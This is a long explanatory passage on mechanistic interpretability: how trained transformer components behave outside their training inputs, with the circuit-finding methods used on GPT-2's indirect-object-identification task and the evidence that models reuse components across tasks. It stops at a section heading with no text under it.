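# How learned neural network components behave outside the inputs and tasks they were trained on

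## What is a learned component, and what counts as use beyond its training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Developers choose the examples and the procedure that adjusts the weights, but they do not write the resulting function. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) states that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind the abilities their models acquire. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those mechanisms by taking trained networks apart, and they have found parts with recognisable jobs, such as copying a name from earlier in a text. Finding a part's job does not show whether it will keep doing that job when the inputs change or when someone puts it to another use, and training determines this less than one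 might expect.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from the transformer, the design behind current language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that GPT, Gemini and Claude all use its decoder-only form. In this form, each position in a text can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and keeps one running vector for each position, the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to that vector. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, the update at layer *l* is

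h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention heads and f is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. For a sense of scale, Gaperon, the open model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the head adds the weighted average of the values to the current position's residual stream. The weights always sum to one, so the head attends to some positions even when no earlier token is relevant.

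An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as the common ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs contributed, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out. Leaving aside some normalisation steps, one can therefore split a logit into one term per component. These terms cover only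 the components' direct effects on the logit. A head also changes the input to every later layer, and that influence can be larger.

In this design, every head and neuron runs at every position of every text, whether or not it is useful there. A component in a late layer receives only the sum of what earlier parts have added, not the prompt itself, so its input can be unfamiliar either because the prompt is strange or because someone has altered an earlier part.

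### Components, circuits and the word "purpose"

Here, a component is any part of a trained network that people can study or change separately: a neuron, an attention head, a group of them, or a module that developers added later. These divisions are partly for convenience. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things and some representations seem to span several layers.

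A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for much of a model's behaviour on a task. A simple example is the induction circuit, which *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats as a good candidate for a mechanism that recurs across models. For example, a text might contain "Dr Okafor" and later "Dr" again, with each word a single token. At the position of "Okafor", a previous-token head adds information that the preceding token was "Dr". At the second "Dr", an induction head attends mostly to positions where the preceding token matches the current one. It copies "Okafor" from there, which raises that token's logit.

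To say that training gave the induction head the purpose of continuing repeated sequences is shorthand. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes training a language model as maximising the probability it assigns to a body of text. This is equivalent to minimising a loss that is high when the model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. Gradient descent, the usual method, calculates for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss on the current batch of examples, moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on the next batch. The calculation does not refer to heads, circuits or any jobs they might have.

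Saying that an attention head "is for copying names" means roughly that copying names lowered the loss on the training texts, and that many small adjustments gave the head weights that copy names. This explanation doesn't specify where the copying should stop. An engineer who designs a valve can specify the pressures at which it is safe to use, but no such specification exists for a head unless somebody works it out afterwards. Because the head had no intended use, "use beyond training" has to mean a departure from the inputs and the loss that shaped its weights.

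### Three kinds of use beyond training

In the simplest case, the model is unchanged but the component receives inputs unlike most of its training data. For example, an attention head trained mostly on English prose might process a log of chess moves, or text in a language that made up very little of the training data.

A model can also reuse a component for another task. Trott notes that induction heads in some cases match tokens of the same general type as well as exact repeats, which might help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt, although researchers dispute how much the heads contribute to that. Reuse can begin during training, as the weights of later layers adjust to use what an earlier head already supplies. The new task is then within the training data, and the use is "beyond" only the job that researchers found first. Reuse can also begin at run time, when a prompt sets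 up a task that never occurred in training and existing components combine to handle it. The difference matters because training could correct errors in a combination that formed while it ran, but not in one that first appears in deployment.

People also use components with models other than the ones they were trained with. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a fixed model to give it a skill or a style, and someone may later attach it to a different version of that model. The same prompt then produces a different residual stream, so the adapter can receive an unfamiliar internal state even when the text is familiar. A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers, typically after training on human judgements of which answer is better. Developers may go on using it to score a newer model whose answers look different.

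### The training distribution and the discovery set

The training distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, on which developers trained a model or component. Inputs or internal states that were absent or very rare there are out-of-distribution, or OOD. (Usage varies. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) counts test data as OOD whenever they come from any distribution other than the training one, which is broader.)

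The definition includes frequencies because training determines behaviour more firmly for some inputs than for others, even within the training range. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights among other things, and measured how far apart their next-token probabilities were. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words than on infrequent tokens and content words. A training distribution therefore thins out gradually at its edge, and where to start calling an input OOD is partly a choice.

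Researchers cannot check what a component does on the whole training distribution, so they pick some prompts, watch or alter the component while the model processes them, and describe what they see. Those prompts are the discovery set, which is usually tiny compared with the training distribution. For example, Trott used ten English stories of about 1,000 words to look for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of open models trained on about 300 billion tokens each. The heads behaved very consistently across the stories, but this doesn't show how they behave on other kinds of text. Trott also notes that an attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence of what a head is doing.

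A prompt can fall outside one of these ranges and inside the other. A page of computer code lies outside a discovery set of English stories, though the model may have trained on millions of such pages. If it did, and a head does something unexpected on the code, the researchers' description is the first thing to doubt, because training shaped the head on similar inputs. The reverse can happen when researchers test for induction with a string of random tokens repeated twice, a standard method. Such strings are in the discovery set, but almost nothing like them occurs in text that people write. A description that holds up on them may fail on ordinary prose, even though that prose is not OOD for the model.

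### Why training leaves new inputs open

The smallest possible case is a unit with two inputs and two weights, which computes

output = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂.

Suppose someone trains the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to output 1 on the input (1,1) and 0 on the input (0,0). The model outputs 0 on (0,0) whatever its weights are, so only the (1,1) example constrains them, by requiring w₁ + w₂ = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and all of them fit the training data perfectly.

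The starting weights determine which pair training reaches. The squared error on (1,1) is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and its slope is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) with respect to either weight. Gradient descent therefore adds the same amount to both weights at each step, so the difference between them never changes. With a step size of 0.1, a unit that starts at (0,0) moves to (0.2, 0.2), then (0.32, 0.32), and ends at (0.5, 0.5), where it averages its inputs. A unit that starts at (0.8, −0.2) moves to (0.88, −0.12) and ends at (1,0), where it copies its first input.

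| Input | Averaging unit (0.5, 0.5) | Copying unit (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), in training | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1), in training | 1 | 1 |
| (3,3), new | 3 | 3 |
| (1,0), new | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0,1), new | 0.5 | 0 |

Every solution gives the same output in the row for (3,3), even though that input is as absent from training as (1,0). This is because the constraint w₁ + w₂ = 1 fixes the output whenever the two inputs are equal. Training can therefore determine the output for an input outside its distribution. It leaves the output undetermined when that output depends on something that never varied in the training inputs.

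This behaviour of gradient descent is an instance of a general result. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that when gradient descent reaches zero loss on a squared-error objective in a linear model with more weights than examples, it ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point. The rule does not carry over neatly to real networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that with ReLU neurons, the training data influence which solution gradient descent reaches in a way that has no counterpart in linear models. Real networks do still have many solutions that fit the training data equally well.

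D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Their simplest illustration is an epidemic forecast with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A β of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a β of 0.7 with two both give growth of 0.2 per day, but the epidemics peak with roughly 30% and 4.5% of the population infected at once. They also found underspecification in a practical setting, using 1,000 versions of a linear model that predicts eye pressure from genetic data. All did about equally well on British test subjects. On subjects from other backgrounds their accuracy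 varied far more, and a model's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135).

Some failures on new inputs happen because the training data rewarded the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every retrained copy would probably share this fault, whereas with underspecification, the behaviour on new inputs changes when the model is retrained with another seed.

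In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Every training string either passed or failed both of two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and the other requiring them to nest properly. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same type. The researchers then tested strings such as "))((", which pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule. Of the 270 models, 66 accepted every such string, 28 rejected at least nine in ten, and many fell in between. Changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training examples, could shift the share of these strings that a model rejected by more than 90 percentage points.

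Another 18 models judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. They cannot have used that rule on the training strings, where it would have mislabelled half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit that was useful early in training and that the models later learned to suppress, but only on familiar strings. All 18 were trained without weight decay, a common technique that steadily pulls weights towards zero during training. In the two-weight example, the data do not affect the difference between the weights, so weight decay would shrink it and both starting points would end near (0.5, 0.5). Weight decay narrows the range of outcomes but does not guarantee the intended one. In the parentheses models, it favoured the nesting rule with two layers and the counting rule with one or three.

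### Two senses of "unpredictable"

Someone who has seen only a two-weight unit's outputs on the training inputs cannot tell whether it will output 0.5 or 1 on (1,0), and a longer record of the same kind would not help. The output is unpredictable from past behaviour. It is still predictable from the mechanism, because someone who knows the two weights can calculate the output in advance, so it is not unpredictable in the stronger sense.

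In the stronger sense, a component of a large network is unpredictable from the known mechanism when the best description researchers have gives a wrong forecast for a new input, or none. Anyone who has the weights can run the input and get the logits, which the weights fix apart from small numerical noise. But people usually want to forecast behaviour on inputs nobody has tried, using a description of the mechanism that is far shorter than the network. Sharkey and colleagues include this in their definition of understanding, which covers using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs". They also insist that any account of what a component does is a hypothesis until it has passed tests.

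How often that happens has to be tested, and the results from the parentheses models are somewhat encouraging. Models with a head whose attention tracked the nesting on strings like those in training usually rejected the badly nested strings too, so inspecting the models' internals helped predict behavior that could not be predicted from accuracy on familiar strings. The largest of those models had about 153,000 weights.

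## How do researchers find out what a component does?

A transformer with 153,000 weights is small enough to inspect head by head. Researchers developed many of their methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million weights and 144 attention heads. Most of these methods took their present form in 2022 and 2023, in studies of short artificial prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

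The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced how GPT-2 small uses 26 attention heads to do it. The task is now one of the field's most studied examples.

### The task and its score

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with common first names, places and objects. In every prompt the subject ("John") appears twice and the indirect object ("Mary") once. A simple algorithm is enough to get the answer:

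1. Find all the names in the sentence (John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They scored the model by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit difference of d makes the right name e^d times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size on a single prompt would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts. But the score doesn't account for any other words, and the right name's average probability was only 49%.

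Like a single logit, the logit difference splits into one direct contribution per component, which makes it convenient for studying heads and MLPs.

### Watching a component at work

The simplest method is to run the model over a large body of text and read the passages where a component is most active. If a neuron's strongest activations all fall on the names of rivers, one might call it a river neuron. These top-activating examples show what activates the component most strongly in the texts searched, but not what causes its weaker, more common activations or whether the rest of the model uses its output. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, warn that such examples can mislead.

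Researchers can also look at an attention head's weights. On the IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found three late heads whose attention weight from the last word of the prompt to "Mary" averaged 0.59. This suggests that the heads copy the name, but attention alone does not prove it, and the model might answer just as well without them. Researchers have to interfere with the heads to find out.

### Ablation

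In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution, put something else in its place, and measure how much the output changes. There are three common choices for the replacement.

Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. But zero may be an unusual value for that component, and later layers may depend on its average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation.

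Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across those prompts and keeps information that is constant, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts that used the same templates as the IOI prompts but had three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". This kept information about the sentence's grammar but removed the information that one name occurs twice. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have kept both, because every IOI prompt repeats a name.

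Resampling ablation replaces a component's output with its output on one other input. The replacement is a value the component really produces, although the rest of the model is processing a different text. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer this method, citing an argument that replacing outputs with zeros or averages pushes the model too far from activations that can actually occur. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, think averages are a reasonable alternative in practice.

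An ablation can miss a component's role if other components can take over, whatever replacement is used. When Wang and colleagues removed all three of the heads that attended to "Mary", the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Similarly, removing any single MLP layer after the first had little effect, but removing all of those layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model gave "John" the higher logit. A small effect therefore shows only that the model can do without the component on the prompts tested, with the replacement used and everything else intact.

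### Activation patching

Activation patching goes back to at least 2020 and underlies most later methods. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. The clean run processes the original prompt, and the researchers store every activation.
2. The corrupt run processes a changed prompt that lacks the information needed for the task.
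3. The patched run repeats one of these, but with one component's activation taken from the other. Everything after that component computes as normal.

Researchers test whether a component is necessary by putting its corrupt activation into the clean run ("noising"), and whether it is sufficient to restore the answer by putting its clean activation into the corrupt run ("denoising"). For IOI, Hanna and colleagues corrupt the prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupt one. If restoring one head's clean activation raises it to 0.7, that head alone recovers a fifth of the effect.

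The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components a patching experiment can detect. A component that registers "a person's name comes next" should have much the same activation whether the second name is "John" or "Sally". Patching it changes almost nothing, so the experiment does not detect it, even if the model would not predict a name at all without it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, say that the choice of changed input largely defines the task. A patching experiment tests what depends on the difference between two sets of prompts, and can miss components that respond to what the prompts share.

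### Path patching and the IOI circuit

Activation patching mixes a head's direct effect with its effects through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure one route at a time, from a "sender" head to a "receiver", which can be another head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream. The method takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store all activations.
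2. Run it on the changed prompt and store those too.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, with the sender set to its value from the changed prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. The MLPs recompute. Record what the receiver would get.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more with the receiver set to that recorded value, let everything afterwards compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

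Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found three heads that attend to "Mary", which they called name-mover heads, and two that made the right answer less likely. They then looked for heads that affect the name-movers' queries, and found four. When they patched all four, the name-movers attended more to the first "John". After two more rounds of patching, they reached the heads that detect the repeated name.

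| Type of head | Where it acts | What it attends to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | Marks this position as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signals the repetition and where the first "John" was |
| Induction | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
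| S-inhibition | The final "to" | The second "John" | Changes the name-movers' queries so that they avoid "John" |
| Name-mover | The final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative name-mover | The final "to" | Names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |

The first three types correspond roughly to finding the repeated name, the S-inhibition heads to discarding it, and the name-movers to outputting the one that remains. (S stands for subject.)

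The negative name-movers have no role in the algorithm. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would lower its loss when it is wrong. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same general circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium. However, its one active negative head attends only to the second "John" and helps the model by lowering the logit of "John", so a label that fits a head in one model may need changing even for a closely related model.

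Wang and colleagues also tested some of the heads outside the IOI templates, on strings of 100 random tokens repeated twice. Of all the heads in the model, the two previous-token heads attended most strongly to the preceding token, and two of the duplicate-token heads were among the three that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence. The descriptions of these four heads therefore hold on two very different sets of inputs. A third duplicate-token head failed the test. On ordinary web text, it mostly attended to the current token, but it attended to an earlier occurrence when the token was a repeated name. The IOI prompts alone could not have revealed this difference, because the repeated word in them is always a name.

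### Faithfulness

To test whether a circuit accounts for the model's behaviour, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how well the rest does the task. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this with the IOI circuit on 200 prompts. The full model's logit difference was 3.484 and the circuit's was 3.119, so

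faithfulness = 3.119 / 3.484 = 0.895.

The circuit reproduces about 90% of the model's average preference for the right name. The ideal is 100%, because a circuit with a stronger preference than the full model also misrepresents it.

Later work often subtracts a baseline, the score of the model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline).

This gives the same answer when the baseline is 0. If the fully ablated model still scored 1.0, faithfulness for the numbers above would be 2.119 / 2.484 = 0.853. Two faithfulness figures are comparable only if the researchers used the same formula and the same kind of ablation.

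A high faithfulness score does not show that researchers have found all the relevant parts. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer. One circuit alone would be perfectly faithful but only half the mechanism. To check for missing parts, they removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model and compared the scores. The scores stayed close when the heads were chosen at random. When they searched for the worst cases, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit was missing something. A smaller version of the circuit, without the negative and backup heads, was also about as faithful as the complete circuit.

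The score also depends on what counts as outside the circuit. Makou and colleagues compared two common tests of a circuit, one that keeps only the connections the search selected and one that keeps every outgoing connection of the selected components. Apparent accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, with many rounds of patching. Conmy and colleagues observed that several such studies followed the same three steps. The researchers first chose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric. They then decided how finely to divide the model, and finally patched until they had removed as many components and connections as possible. Conmy and colleagues automated the last step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery).

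ACDC treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the value passed along that edge with the corresponding value from a corrupted prompt, then measures how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

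Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less reliable on other tasks. On two tiny models with known algorithms, it did badly when the researchers replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when they used zeros instead.

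ACDC needs a separate run for every edge, which becomes expensive in larger models. Attribution patching replaces the runs with an estimate:

change in metric ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) × (gradient of the metric).

The gradient measures how fast the metric changes as the activation moves away from its clean value, and the formula assumes that this rate stays constant. Activations are vectors, so the product is a dot product. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to get gradients, gives the gradients for all edges, so EAP takes two forward runs and one backward pass however many edges there are.

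EAP's estimates can be poor. When Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching in a small model, the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered the known circuits better overall than ACDC did. To do this, it only has to score the edges that matter above the others, even if its estimates are inaccurate.

The estimate can be zero even when patching the edge would change the metric. Suppose the metric equals an activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, patching would lower the metric from 1 to 0, a change of −1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0.

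Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the example, five evenly spaced points would put the activation at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The estimate is still off, but it is no longer zero, and it approaches −1 with more points. The intermediate inputs blend the token vectors of two prompts and do not correspond to any text.

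On a test of subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG's circuits did not have this problem. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8.

All of these searches return a list of edges but don't show what the components do. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) names this as the main drawback of automated methods. The list isn't unique either. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task and got different edges even from inputs of the same kind, yet the circuits mostly worked on one another's inputs. An automated search finds one circuit that is good enough on the chosen prompts, by the chosen metric and threshold.

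### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

Researchers sometimes hypothesise that a model calculates an intermediate quantity, and want to know where the model stores it. An interchange intervention tests a possible location by replacing the quantity with its value from another input, in both the hypothesised algorithm and the network, and comparing the outputs. Mueller and colleagues use the example of carrying the one in addition. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If the algorithm runs on 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, it outputs 32 instead of 42. The researchers then run the network on 17 + 25, but replace the activations that they think hold the carry with their values on 30 + 47. If the network also outputs 32, that supports the hypothesis. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the two outputs match.

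Wang and colleagues did something similar to find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. These heads could be transmitting the repeated name itself or the position where it first occurred. The researchers built prompts in which one or both of these signals pointed to the wrong name, and patched the four heads' outputs from those prompts into normal runs. The results roughly fitted the equation

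logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each signal is +1 when it is correct and −1 when it is inverted. With only the position inverted, the equation gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. With both inverted it gives −3.30, against a measured −3.16. The heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first stood. An account this specific can be wrong in a measurable way, which makes it more useful for prediction than a label like "S-inhibition".

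A quantity may be spread across several heads or neurons, so distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for it along any set of directions in an activation vector. DAS starts with random perpendicular directions, swaps only the part of the vector that lies along them, and trains the directions until the swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts. Because the directions are trained to fit the hypothesis, good results on the training pairs are weak evidence for it, and researchers have to check the directions on other pairs.

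DAS does not always find the variable researchers are looking for. In Llama-3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues got a match for the carry on 54% of pairs on average, and on 65% in the best layer. In Gemma-2 2B, the results were no better than chance. The models may not calculate a carry at all, or they may store it in a form that straight directions cannot capture. Mueller and colleagues also left out every pair in which the model answered either prompt wrongly, so the results describe the mechanism only on prompts the model answers correctly.

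### Reading a head's function from its weights

Suppose one of the name-mover heads did something different in French legal documents. The circuit's faithfulness and the patching effects measured on the IOI prompts would stay the same, because neither the discovery set nor the replacement prompts include such documents. Nainani and colleagues note that researchers typically analyse a circuit only on the prompt format they used to find it. Researchers have worked out how some small models behave on all their training inputs, but Conmy and colleagues call this currently intractable for language models.

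The weights don't depend on any prompt. A head's weights combine into two matrices. The QK matrix takes the residual stream at two positions and gives the score that determines how much one attends to the other. The OV matrix determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. If one multiplies the OV matrix by the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other, the result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

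M = E · OV · U.

The table's entry for a pair of tokens shows how strongly the head raises the second token's logit when it attends to the first. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, like GPT-2's, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. In a head that copies, the largest entries lie on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this method to check the name-mover heads. They took each name's vector after the first MLP layer, applied the head's OV matrix as though the head were attending fully to that name, and converted the result to logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This shows that the heads can copy names whatever the rest of the sentence contains.

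Elhelo and Geva extended the approach to whole models, including one with 70 billion weights. For 20 relations, such as country to capital, they measured how often a head's table placed the right target among the top tokens. They compared these scores with what the heads wrote when the model processed real prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals. For turning a word into its last letter, it was 0.67 when they made the head attend only to the word, and 0.36 when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt as usual. Removing the heads that scored highest for capitals lowered accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to zero. Removing random heads lowered it only to 95%.

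Weight-based reading can cover the entire vocabulary and reveal functions that nobody thought to test with a prompt. Its main limitation is that it leaves out context. The OV matrix shows what a head would write if it attended to a token, but not when the head attends to that token. The QK matrix is of limited help here because a late head's queries and keys contain whatever earlier components have written. The name-movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John" because the S-inhibition heads have changed their queries, which the token embeddings of the two names would not reveal. The table also covers only direct effects on the logits.

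### Which methods are standard now

By 2025, researchers had many competing methods, so Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare them. It uses four tasks, including IOI, and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model represents a quantity, such as the carry in addition.

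For circuits, MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. One of its two scores is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is perfect. On IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, EAP-IG scored 0.03 and patching every edge individually scored 0.02. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, EAP-IG scored 0.02 but individual patching scored 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest that individual patching could have done worse there because they ran this slower method on fewer examples, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are patched at once. EAP-IG had the best average over all tasks.

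DAS did best overall at locating quantities. Features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to split activations into more interpretable parts, did no better than ordinary neurons. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), teams in a competition later that year improved on the existing methods by combining several circuit-finding methods, filtering out components with unstable effects, and using nonlinear techniques to locate quantities.

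Researchers still use the older methods. All of MIB's evaluations are based on patching with a changed input, and Makou and colleagues used ACDC in 2026. IOI in GPT-2 small is also still a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses it partly because researchers already know so much about the circuit. MIB's private test set for IOI uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data, so a method cannot score well just by finding components that handle the familiar names.

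## Do models reuse the same components for different tasks?

If a model had a separate circuit for every task, the IOI circuit would explain how GPT-2 handles one kind of sentence and little else. Merullo and colleagues point out that researchers with a full collection of such circuits would be no better off than with the whole model. They therefore looked for the IOI heads in a second task that doesn't involve names.

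### Names and colours in GPT-2 medium

In the second task, Colored Objects, the model reads a list of three objects with their colours and has to name the colour of one of them. For example, the list might be a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. Each prompt starts with one worked example, which is enough to make the model answer with a colour. Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did the task badly. The medium model always gave one of the three listed colours, but it picked the right one on only 49.6% of 1,000 prompts, compared with 33% for guessing. On IOI, it ranked the right name above the other name every time.

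Merullo and colleagues ran path patching on both tasks and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage. The two circuits contained 32 distinct heads, and 25 of these (78%) were in both. In each circuit, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and name-mover heads copy the answer. In the Colored Objects example, the repeated word is "pencil", which appears in the list and again in the question.

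The circuits differ in what they do with the repetition. In IOI, three S-inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, whereas in Colored Objects, three "content-gatherer" heads collect information about the object in the question and steer the mover heads towards its colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content-gatherer heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to guessing, compared with 49.9% when they did the same to three random heads from the same layers.

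The S-inhibition heads also respond to the colours, but their output doesn't help. They spread their attention over the listed colours and the answer to the worked example, without favouring the wrong colours. Replacing their activations with those from another prompt even raised the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative name-mover, the fourth head that matters only in IOI, attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is contributing little.

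### Supplying the missing signal

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether these four heads would help if they attended to the right places. They forced each head to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the S-inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative name-mover raised it to 78.1%.

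The researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so these figures don't measure how well the model could do unaided. The gain from the negative name-mover is almost automatic, because this head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to and the researchers pointed it at the wrong answers. The S-inhibition heads are more informative because they act mainly through the mover heads. After the intervention, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the IOI circuit.

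Forcing a head's attention skips the step in which the head selects a position, so the experiment tests only what happens afterwards. That later step works for colours as well as names, but the selection fails. In IOI, selection depends on a repeated name, and the colours in the list don't repeat. Merullo and colleagues also suspect that information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late for the S-inhibition heads to use, since those heads are in layers 12 and 13 and the content-gatherers are in layers 11 to 13. Knowing the IOI circuit therefore made it possible to predict what the heads would do once they attended to the right words, but not whether they would attend to them in a new task.

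One mover head attends too strongly to the word "brown" and copies it, which causes a large share of the model's errors. This fault would be hard to find by testing the head on names.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

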